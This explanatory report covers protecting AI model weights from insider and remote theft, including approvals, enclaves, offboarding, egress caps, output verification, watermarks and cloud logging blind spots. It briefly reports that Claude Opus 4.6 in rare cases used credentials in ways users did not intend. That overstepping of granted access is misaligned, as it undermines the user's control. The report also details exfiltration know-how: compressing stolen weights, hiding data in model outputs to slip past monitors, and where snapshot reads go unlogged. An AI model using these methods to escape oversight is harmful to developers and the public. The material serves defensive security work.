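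The system, rather than the requester, should pick the approvers, and it should show them any earlier refusals. If a requester can try 20 people, each of whom is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two would consent to a given bad request is about 1.7 per cent, even if all 20 judge independently. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating the duty of approving requests to reduce the risk of collusion.

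A developer can measure how often approvers wrongly grant access by submitting fake requests that they ought to refuse, but this takes many requests. If approvers refuse all of 100 fake requests, their true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because approvers with that error rate would refuse all 100 about one time in twenty.

Two approvals give little protection against an attacker who controls both approvers' laptops. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay (for example, at least 24 hours) before a change to the weight interface's code takes effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block a malicious change.

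A software agent that works through an employee's account has the employee's permissions, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had in very rare cases used credentials in ways the user did not intend. An agent should have its own account with narrower permissions. An agent's approval should not count as the second approval, because two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

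### Emergency access

If damaged copies of the weights on some servers make the online service start to fail at night, the on-call engineer has to replace them while the usual approvers are asleep. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of two-person control where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Few outages are that serious, but most companies will still want a way to act quickly.

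An emergency credential, often called break-glass access, lets one person act without prior approval and justify it afterwards. It should be narrower than ordinary access, because an engineer responding to an outage only needs to tell the servers to reload the approved checkpoint, and the system can check the hash itself. Probably no outage would require copying the weights to a laptop. Using the credential should alert the security team immediately, and it should expire within about an hour.

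By the next working day, someone who was not involved should compare the log with the incident to check whether the service was really failing and whether the engineer did anything unrelated to the repair. The reviewer should also confirm that the credential has stopped working and count how often staff use the emergency route. One use a quarter is plausible, but weekly use suggests that ordinary approval is too slow and that people have started to work around it.

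The emergency route should never allow one person to change the code that protects the weights, because RAND allows no bypass for such code even at SL3. At SL5, security always takes priority over availability. RAND gives the example of a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in the live service.

### Using a model without reading its files

An approval process will sometimes approve the wrong person. To limit the damage, RAND recommends that at SL3 even authorised users have no direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read the files can easily copy them. It suggests three kinds of interface instead, and a developer can use different ones for different work.

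The most restrictive kind keeps the weights on the server and offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can send text and receive text. Trusted researchers can also run inputs through the network and get the final layer's results, as Okafor did. For training, they can send in gradients, which are numbers that indicate how the output should change, and receive the matching gradients for the inputs.

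The review has to be thorough because a function could leak the weights without copying a file. A function that returns a single weight may look harmless, but a program could extract the weights by calling it 500 billion times. RAND similarly warns about letting engineers choose the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) when they run the model.

Another option is a secure environment where researchers can run any code they like on the weights, with a limit on how much data may leave. Finally, engineers can work freely on a network with no outside connections, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device. This is the most flexible option, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. It also relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper.

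Researchers bear much of the burden of these controls. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives full access to the weights and so fits none of the three arrangements. If Okafor wants results from the middle layers, which her interface does not return, she will have to wait for a review of a new function or move to one of the more flexible environments. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights, so every program would need testing and a digital signature before it could run there.

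RAND's SL3 also limits access to 100 people for the environment with an egress limit, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies of the weights. No third-party service gets access. If a company can be 98 per cent sure that each person won't steal the weights, as Sella Nevo assumes for illustration, the chance that at least one of the 20 would is still about 33 per cent, so each copy also needs several approvals.

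RAND's experts disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Some said the weights cannot be secure without this cut, while others thought it unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers also called for tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information after the recorder was discovered at OpenAI.

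RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right for researchers, since a hundred people who can only run a model are probably a smaller risk than ten who can copy it. Restricted interfaces help less with administrators, who maintain the machines underneath the interface.

### Confidential computing

An administrator who can snapshot a disk or inspect a server's memory has no need of Okafor's interface. Confidential computing is meant to block this route. It decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. The key goes only to hardware and software that have passed a check, in a process that typically runs as follows:

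1. The developer stores the checkpoint in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, its chip computes hashes of the firmware and of the program it is about to run.
3. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
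5. The approved program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and returns only the model's answers.

An administrator can still stop this server, restore a backup, or copy the disk or protected memory, but the copies contain only encrypted data. If the administrator alters the program so that it writes out the weights, its hash changes and the key service does not send the key. The remaining danger is that someone adds the altered program to the approved list, so control over that list is as sensitive as the weights, and changes to it need multi-party authorisation.

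RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. By late 2025 Google was using it in a commercial service, Private AI Compute, which runs models such as Gemini in enclaves on Google's own AI chips. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) cites this service but describes enclaves as only one layer of defence. It proposes a second layer that would make a model unusable without separate authorisation, even if its files leaked.

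The hardware still had gaps in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, when the AI chip ought to control this itself. Commercial products do not claim to stop physical attacks, so they offer no guarantee against a technician who can open the machine. Existing products also do not prevent someone from extracting the weights by combining several permitted operations.

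Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts where further work would matter most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. In 2026, confidential computing could reasonably defend against a dishonest system administrator if other people controlled the approved list, but it was not yet dependable against someone with physical access to the chips.

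### What a disabled account leaves working

When someone leaves, disabling their account stops them from logging in again, but other routes to the weights may stay open.

| What may still work | Why | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Issued tokens (temporary credentials) | Many services check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether the account still exists | Short lifetimes, and a list of cancelled tokens that every service checks |
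| Signed links | The link itself carries permission to download, so its holder needs no account | Short expiry times; if necessary, cancelling the key that signed the link |
| Open sessions | Some systems check the account only at login | Forced log-out and closed connections |
| Service accounts | They belong to programs, but the leaver may know their passwords | A new owner and new credentials |
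| Shared keys | Disabling one person's account does not change a key that several people know | A new key on every system that uses the old one |
| Copies already taken | Files on another machine do not depend on the account | Destruction of the copy, or of every copy of its key if the files are encrypted |

Short token lifetimes give only limited protection. Suppose an employee receives a one-hour token at 08:55 and the company disables the account at 09:00. The token still works for 55 minutes, and a 10-gigabit link can carry the one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If the token allows the employee to read the files and nothing else limits the transfer, they could copy the whole model four times before the token expires. The company therefore has to cancel tokens as well as let them expire. Anthropic also refuses requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid credential,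 so a stolen token should be useless on an attacker's own machines.

Revocation can also begin only once somebody knows it is needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes what appears to be the vendor case involving Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the vendors' data-labelling workers used a security flaw to get an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. With it they reached Mythos Preview and other models they did not need for their work. The route had been open for several weeks when an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Regularly comparing each vendor's use with its assigned work might have caught the problem much earlier.

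### When an employee or research partner leaves

CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insider crime since 2001. It found that many of the employees who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. It recommends reviewing departing employees' activity more closely around that time.

The AI cases fit this pattern only partly. Xuechen Li allegedly copied files three days before he resigned. Ding downloaded Google's documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. A 30-day review would have covered that download but missed his main series of uploads to the cloud, which ended more than seven months earlier. For people who have had access to weights, the review should go back as far as the logs do.

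Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Most cases had no such sign on record.

An employee usually knows about a resignation before the employer does, so even immediate revocation may come too late. The best protection is for the person to have had little standing access in the first place. A clear sequence still closes the routes that remain:

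1. On the day of notice, the company stops new grants and cancels any that the handover does not require. It also removes the person as an approver and as a holder of part of a key. If it is dismissing someone, it does this just before telling them.
2. The security team lists the person's accounts, tokens, keys, service accounts and known copies, and reviews past access to the weights.
3. During the notice period, any remaining work goes through an interface that cannot return the weights, with permissions that last only hours. A colleague takes over the service accounts.
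4. On leaving, the company disables the account first, so that the person cannot create new credentials. It then cancels tokens and links, closes sessions, replaces shared keys and collects devices.
5. Someone tests the old credentials and records the time at which each one failed.
6. The leaver signs a statement about any copies they hold. For at least the next 30 days, the security team watches for attempts to use the old credentials.

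Most people who leave a company have done nothing wrong, and applying the same steps to everyone who leaves avoids singling people out. NIST's guidance warns that using personnel records in insider-threat work raises serious privacy concerns, and it recommends involving lawyers in the monitoring.

A research partner's access is harder to manage because the partner runs its own accounts. The developer cannot disable a login at a university and may never hear that a student has left the project. The contract should therefore name every person with access, require prompt notice when one of them leaves, and set an end date for the arrangement. Some weeks before that date, the partner should list every copy it holds, including backups and reduced-precision versions, and the developer should stop supplying new ones. On the end date, the developer should cancel the partner's accounts and keys and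 test that they no longer work.

The effect of revoking a partner's access depends on how the partner got the model. If the weights can run only in an enclave that gets its key from the developer, the developer can refuse to release the key again. A server that is already running may still have the old key in memory, so the enclave's program should be built to request a new one every few hours and shut down without it. If the partner holds unencrypted files, cancelling its accounts doesn't affect them, so the partner has to destroy them and prove that it did. Giving a partner an interface from the start, rather than the weights, is much better whenever the research allows it.

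### What the four laboratories say they do

Anthropic has published the most specific account. In 2025 it introduced a stronger tier of protection, called ASL-3, for its more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* refers to more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. The longer report that Anthropic published in May 2025 also mentions two-party authorisation. The February 2026 risk report adds that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights.

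In the same report, however, Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition covers everyone who would use the approval process, though the controls may still stop some of them.

According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company goes further in its recommendations for the industry, advising developers to protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive and referring to RAND's SL4. Some of the February details may be out of date. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the appendix on weight security changed in the August edition because of concern about the models' hacking abilities.

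The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for especially limited access to weights and strong multi-factor authentication, and says that access may require additional approvals. It doesn't specify when those approvals are required or who gives them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with promising extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" risk threshold, even if the company only uses the model internally, but finds the details of those security measures vague or missing.

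Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each of its capability thresholds, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It does not explain who approves access to Gemini's weights. Meta said in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework it would limit access to a core research team if a model reached its "high" risk threshold, and to a small number of experts if it reached "critical".

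Outside checks have mostly covered developers' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave one developer zero for numerical containment targets. The developer had promised strong access controls once its models showed certain dangerous abilities, but had set no numerical targets. These grades measure how precise a promise is, so a company could score well without keeping its promises.

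METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The review did not cover weight security. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which is a weaker claim than an auditor's finding that its controls on weights work.

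*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading developers' security at roughly SL3. This is one writer's judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exception, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with significant access. None of these assessments tested whether an employee at any of the four companies could reach the weights without a second person's approval.

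## Limiting how fast weights can leave, and tracing copies that do

Approvals and restricted interfaces reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, but they offer little protection once an attacker controls a server that has already decrypted them. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, can then slow the theft. If a copy gets out anyway, a hidden mark in the weights can help the developer identify which copy leaked.

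### From thirteen minutes to a thousand days

If the developer lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the system that holds the weights, a one-terabyte model takes 1,000 days to transfer, instead of 13 minutes on an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second link.

Such a low limit can be practical because text is small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A server with 30,000 such users would need to send out only 0.9 GB a day. The method depends on weights being much larger than this text, so it does little to protect know-how, which can be written down in a small file.

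Limits on outgoing data protect a very large service less well. If 100 million users each receive 30 kilobytes a day, the service sends out 3 TB a day, three times the size of the model. Capping each server separately helps only if the attacker controls few of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For the one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, well under a daily cap of 1 GB. A large service therefore has to monitor its total outgoing traffic and check what that traffic contains.

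The cap should be enforced at the boundary of the environment that holds the weights, on equipment that all outgoing traffic has to pass through, because an attacker who controlled a server could switch off a limit that ran on it. RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on output rate among its measures for SL4, but cautions that not every expert supported every recommendation. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech, so that the language model's servers never need a fast connection to the outside.

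When traffic reaches the cap, the equipment can hold back the rest and alert the security team. If the traffic was legitimate, customers stop getting answers, which tempts the developer to set the cap too high. An alarm set at a lower level can give someone time to investigate before the cap cuts anyone off.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights reside, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic did not publish the size of the cap, but it expected to reach limits "over time" that were low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

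To set limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this work has already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company also sees the limits as preparation for keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

### The chance that a slow theft goes unnoticed

A cap gives the developer time, but the extra time is only useful if someone notices the theft. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who has taken over a server that answers customers. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers and collect them through accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days this takes is:

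T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden content. Brown and colleagues call c the compression ratio, but the formula works only if c is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression, so compressing the weights 16-fold makes c 1/16. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance that all of it goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T.

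Suppose the hidden outflow, E × N × s, is 1 GB a day and the defender has a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing it each day. Stealing the full terabyte takes 1,000 days and succeeds with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If the thief first shrinks the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the theft takes 62.5 days and succeeds about 73 per cent of the time.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, so the defender can make up for the shrinkage by cutting the outflow to a sixteenth or by raising the daily chance of detection 16-fold. With an 8 per cent chance of detection each day, the 62.5-day theft again succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

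Brown and colleagues' own estimates are for a model of roughly GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion parameters taking up 3.6 TB. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and assume that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. At those maximum values, the formula gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Hidden outflow per day | Time for the full weights | Time at 1/32 of the size |
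|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression. A cap high enough to allow video offers almost no protection against this attacker, which is a good reason to keep the language model's servers separate from video traffic.

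The probabilities are much less certain than the times, because nobody has measured p. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 per cent a day and call the value highly situational. They also keep p the same however fast the attacker works, although a thief who sends more data each day is probably easier to spot. A developer can use the model to compare defences, but not to estimate how likely a theft is to succeed.

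### How far the weights will shrink

A developer that reduces a model's precision to save money needs the smaller version to work immediately. A thief can accept more damage and repair it later with additional training, which still costs far less than training a new model.

Brown and colleagues tested how much further this lets a thief compress a model. Their main result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on 1 billion tokens to restore its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 0.58 bits, or about 28-fold, the score was 48.4 per cent.

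Qwen2-7B, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, did worse despite milder compression. It fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The researchers gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model. That may explain the difference, but they did not test the larger model with a billion tokens.

Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times in their abstract, and suggest in the text that 160 times may be possible for Llama-3-70B. They base the Llama figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because they lacked the computing resources to test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Larger models had smaller matching errors, which is a reason to worry about frontier models but not evidence that those models would still work after compression.

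A developer should still account for the compressed size when setting its cap. Compressed to a sixteenth of its size, the one-terabyte model is 62.5 GB, so the cap would have to be 62.5 MB a day for the theft to still take 1,000 days.

Making the weights themselves harder to steal seems less promising. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. They also examined a scheme that regularly rearranges the weights on the server without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo this, and concluded that the scheme is not enough on its own.

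### Checking answers against a second computation

Another approach is to reduce how much of the traffic can carry stolen data, rather than reduce its total volume. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the answers leaving a server are the ones the model would have produced.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses random numbers to pick one. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If someone runs the same model on the same text with the same seed, it should pick nearly the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and those changes show up when someone compares the answer with the rerun.

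In the proposed design, the system that passes answers to customers logs every input, output and seed, along with the exact version of the model. An isolated server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If the recomputed answers differ from the logged ones by more than expected, the security team investigates.

The two runs never match perfectly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that this leaves about 2 per cent of tokens with more than one plausible choice. Their test scores how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors. An attacker can avoid detection only by hiding data in tokens where those errors could also have changed the choice.

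They tried the test on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the output could carry hidden data without triggering the test. At that rate, if a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, a thief hiding data in all of its output would need more than 200 days to take a one-terabyte model, compared with one day if nobody checked.

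This estimate assumes the weights are at full size. If the thief can shrink them to a sixteenth of their size, the time falls from 200 days to about 12.5. Cutting the service's traffic to 100 GB a day would raise it to 125 days, so the check works best together with a low cap on traffic.

The rate of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in their abstract and 0.01 per cent in the body of the paper. For an honest answer of 500 tokens, the higher rate would mean about five wrongly flagged tokens, and the lower rate would mean about one wrongly flagged token in every twenty answers. Either way, the developer has to combine results from many tokens before acting, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to its security team. A software fault may also trigger an alert, so the system is useful for finding bugs, but an alert does not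 prove theft.

The argument that checking would take little compute is plausible. The checking server can process a finished answer in a single pass, whereas the original server had to produce it token by token, so checking short texts is roughly three to five times as efficient as generating them. The developer also needs to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of messages carry hidden data, 460 random messages are enough for a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, however many messages the service sends. For the same chance of including at least 100, the developer would need to sample 12,460. However, Rinberg and colleagues did not measure the cost of running the system in a live service.

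The design also relies on people and machines that an insider might control. It assumes that the logs are complete and unaltered, that nobody can predict which answers the server will check, and that the server has not been compromised. The server needs its own copy of the weights, so it is one more place to protect. The logs contain customers' conversations, so the researchers suggest replacing users' identities with temporary pseudonyms during the first stage of an investigation.

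### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark that differs in each copy, so the developer can trace a leaked file to its recipient. Mistral may have done this with Miqu.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records when and where a copy was made. It works in three steps:

1. The developer turns the time and place into a string of 128 bits and adds some redundancy, so that it can recover the message even if a few bits change.
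2. It makes very small changes to a secret selection of the weights in one layer of the model. The changes follow a secret pattern that encodes the message.
3. To identify a leaked copy, it looks at the same weights and compares them with the secret pattern to read the message back.

Marking a layer took about a tenth of a second once the weights were in memory, so a developer could practically mark every copy it makes. The mark also survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits changed, and the researchers still recovered the whole message.

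This test was mild. Repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took 1 billion tokens of training, more than 800 times as many as this test used, so a thief who compresses the weights may damage the mark far more than the experiment did. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They consider watermarking the most attractive of the defences they studied because it is cheap and reasonably robust. The low cost is well supported, but the mark has not been shown to withstand a determined thief.

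A mark can show which copy a leaked file came from, but not who took it. Suppose a leaked file carries the mark of a copy that a developer sent to a university. This is strong evidence that the file came from the university's copy, but a student, an administrator or an outside hacker could have taken it. If 20 people could read that copy, the suspects are those 20 and anyone who might have used their accounts. The developer needs the university's access logs to narrow the search further.

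The developer has to mark the weights before a copy leaves. A snapshot of a marked server carries that server's mark, but if someone copies an unmarked master file, the copy has no mark. Marking also changes the file's hash, so the developer has to record a separate hash for each marked copy.

In court, the recipient may argue that the developer made the incriminating copy itself, since anyone with the secret pattern could add the same mark to another file. The developer will have much stronger evidence if it recorded each mark and its recipient at the time, and if the people who hold the secret patterns do not handle the copies.

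The developer also needs the leaked file to read the mark. Watermarks are therefore most useful when a recipient posts the weights online or when investigators seize a computer. They help little against a spy agency that keeps the files to itself.

### Insiders and the limits of a cap

The attacker in the 1,000-day theft is remote and has to send everything through the capped connection. Brown and colleagues exclude a physical insider who can copy the weights to a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude someone who steals the hardware or sends the weights out through a developer's laptop. Neither the formula nor the 200-fold slowdown applies to an employee who can read the files and carry a drive out of the building.

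Stopping that employee requires both physical controls and interfaces that do not return the weights. RAND's SL3 includes routine, thorough searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, and SL4 prohibits devices near the machines that store the weights.

Exceptions to the cap are another weakness. At 1 GB a day, a developer would need almost three years to send a one-terabyte model to a new data centre, so it has to allow some large transfers. An insider who can grant these exceptions may not need to defeat the cap. Each exception should therefore require multi-party authorisation and cover only one file, one destination and one short period. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as remaining work.

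A cap also applies only to the system it is installed on. If a backup sits on a different network with its own fast connection, a thief can copy it at full speed while traffic from the main system looks normal. The same is true of a partner's copy. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, but its published examples, such as audit logging and protection against insiders, do not specifically include egress limits. A developer has to know where all the copies are before it can cap every route out.

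## Why access logs miss copies in backups, snapshots and replicas

An access log shows who has read the weights only on storage where someone has set up logging, and copies often end up elsewhere. OpenAI presumably relied on such logs for its statement about Abdulrahman Alfozan and its weights.

RAND's examples from outside AI show how ordinary these copies can be. Uber kept backups of its user databases in a less secure environment, and attackers exploited them. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained keys and passwords, through an access token that gave permission to more files than intended. In both cases, the backups could be reached without getting past the protection on the original files.

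RAND's lowest level, SL1, calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. A developer could meet that requirement by logging only its main storage. SL2 applies its rules to every copy, and the developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists access to model files by insiders or through faulty settings among the theft routes to monitor.

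### Eight copies of one checkpoint

Suppose a developer keeps its one-terabyte checkpoint in a bucket, a named container for files in a cloud provider's storage service. A scheduled job maintains a replica on a disk in another region (a separate group of data centres). The cloud provider takes a snapshot of that disk every Sunday, and the developer keeps each snapshot for five weeks. A backup company stores another copy off site.

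1 original + 1 replica + 5 snapshots + 1 off-site backup = 8 copies

An audit of the main bucket covers only the original. The other copies may not show up in the storage bill either, because cloud snapshots usually store only what has changed since the previous snapshot. Five snapshots of an unchanged one-terabyte checkpoint take up little more space than one, although each can restore the whole checkpoint. A weekly schedule creates 52 snapshots a year, and an investigator may need to know who could read one that no longer exists.

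| Copy | What usually makes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original in the bucket | The release team's account | Accounts with permission to read the bucket |
| Replica on a disk | A replication job with its own account | Administrators of the machine that uses the disk |
| Weekly snapshots | A scheduled job, or an administrator | Accounts that can read the snapshot directly or create a disk from it |
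| Off-site backup | A backup service with broad permission to read | Anyone who can run a restore, and possibly the backup company's administrators |

Copies do not automatically inherit the original's permissions. An infrastructure administrator who creates a disk from a snapshot and attaches it to a machine she administers can use her rights on that machine to override the file permissions stored on the disk. The developer should therefore grant snapshot and restore permissions as sparingly as permission to read the weights, a restriction that does not add to the volume of the logs.

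### What cloud providers log by default

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure keep a management log automatically, but customers must switch on most data-access logging themselves. The settings below come mainly from the providers' documentation, including AWS's *Logging data events* and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Both are undated web pages that the companies can revise at any time.

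| Provider | Management log | Data-access log |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | On by default; the free history keeps 90 days | Off by default; costs extra; never appears in the free history |
| Google Cloud | Always on; 400 days | Off by default, except for the BigQuery database service; 30 days unless the customer changes it |
| Microsoft Azure | On by default; 90 days | Off for stored files until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which also determines where the entries go |

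A guide by the vendor InventiveHQ gives the 400-day figure for the log of Google's own automated actions. Google stores the log of administrators' actions in the same place, so the same period should apply.

With these default settings, a developer can see that someone created a bucket or changed its permissions, but not that someone downloaded the checkpoint. AWS's security guidance page *WKLD.07* recommends logging data access for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

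Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* explains that Google leaves this logging off because it can generate large volumes of data, which customers have to pay for. For model weights, the cost is modest. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 entries. If software fetches the checkpoint in 8-megabyte pieces, one full read creates 125,000 entries and costs about 13 cents to log. Two hundred servers that each load the model once would create 25 million entries, which would cost $25 to log. Those entries would take up about 25 GB before compression, at roughly a kilobyte each.

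A reviewer also needs permission to see the entries. Google's ordinary role for viewing logs does not include access to data-access entries in their default location. Someone with only that role could find no entries and wrongly conclude that nobody had read the weights. Giving reviewers a role that includes these entries solves this without extra logging.

### Logging on the original but not on the copy

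A customer who wants to keep AWS logs beyond the free history sets up a trail, which delivers log files to a bucket. The customer chooses what the trail covers. In an example from AWS, a trail includes only one bucket, so it records nothing when a user uploads a file to a second bucket. A trail set to record only writes would also miss every download, even from a bucket it includes.

A developer can easily fail to log reads of a replica if it names only the main bucket when it sets up logging, then adds the replica in a new bucket a year later. AWS offers a setting that logs reads and writes for all current and future buckets in an account. In a busy account, this could log billions of reads that have nothing to do with weights. Keeping the weights and their copies in a separate account reduces the volume, and the setting still covers new buckets in that account from the start.

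Many organisations keep backups in a separate account so that an attacker who takes over the main account cannot delete them. On AWS, if the separate account owns the backup, the main account's trail records only what the main account does with it. Google writes data-access entries to the project that holds the data. In both cases, the developer has to switch on logging where the copy is. If both AWS accounts record the same read, AWS charges for both entries.

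Management logs can have a similar gap, because a trail set up for a single region does not record snapshots being created or copied in another. AWS recommends trails that cover all regions, and its web console creates them by default. The extra log volume is small because management actions are much rarer than reads.

Snapshots of AWS disks have their own data-access log, which customers have to switch on. Before AWS introduced it in July 2021, customers could see when someone had created, copied or shared a snapshot, but not when someone read its contents directly (AWS, 2021). Software reads a snapshot in blocks of 524,288 bytes, so reading a full terabyte creates about 1.9 million log entries, which cost around $2 to record and take up roughly 2 GB.

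Some backup products routinely read snapshots this way. If no product does, the log stays almost empty and costs almost nothing until someone reads a snapshot. Two million sudden entries should then be easy to notice if someone has set an alert.

Sharing a snapshot with another account creates a more serious gap, because AWS does not send log entries to the snapshot's owner when the other account reads the blocks. An auditor who knows that a bucket owner's trail can record reads by other accounts could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the same of snapshots.

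The developer's management log still records that someone shared the snapshot. The developer should treat sharing like handing over the weights, with multi-party authorisation beforehand and an immediate alert afterwards. Each share adds one entry to that log, and AWS does not charge for the first copy of these entries. To see the reads as well, the developer needs logs from the receiving account, which will contain 1.9 million entries for each full read. If that account belongs to a research partner, the contract has to give the developer a right to those logs.

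When someone restores a snapshot or backup to a new disk, the cloud provider's log does not record reads from that disk. The provider records that someone created the disk and attached it to a machine. The machine's operating system then reads the disk directly, so only the machine can record which files someone opened. If the developer deletes the machine after the restore, that record may be lost too.

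*Managing Forensic Recovery in the Cloud* (2024) argues that recording each layer of a cloud system separately is not enough, and that default logging needs additional measures to become reliable. A machine holding a restored checkpoint should send its file-access records to separate storage while it is running. One entry for each file opened is enough. A full read of a 200-file checkpoint adds 200 entries, whereas recording every disk operation could add millions and would provide little more useful information.

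Google creates no audit entries for access to public resources. If someone accidentally makes a backup public, the developer cannot tell from these logs who downloaded it, although the management log does record the permission change. Without any new logging, the developer can prevent the problem with a company-wide rule against public storage and add an alert on permission changes as a second defence.

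### A service's name instead of a person's

An AWS log entry identifies the account behind a request and indicates whether the request came from a user, someone with temporary credentials, or another AWS service. For a scheduled backup, the entry correctly names the backup service. But when an employee asks that service for an extra copy or a restore, the service may do the work under its own account, and the entry for that work names the service instead of the employee.

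The network address may not identify who made a request either. When one of Google's own service accounts makes a request inside Google's network, the log lists the address only as "private", even if a user started the process. Google may also hide a person's email address when it denies them read access, so the log may not show whose attempt to read the weights was refused.

Investigators can also miss a copy by searching the logs for the wrong action. AWS normally records the creation of a disk as CreateVolume, but not when someone creates the disk while launching a machine. In that case, AWS advises customers to search for the launch instead. A list of everyone who created a disk from a snapshot of the weights must therefore include both kinds of entry.

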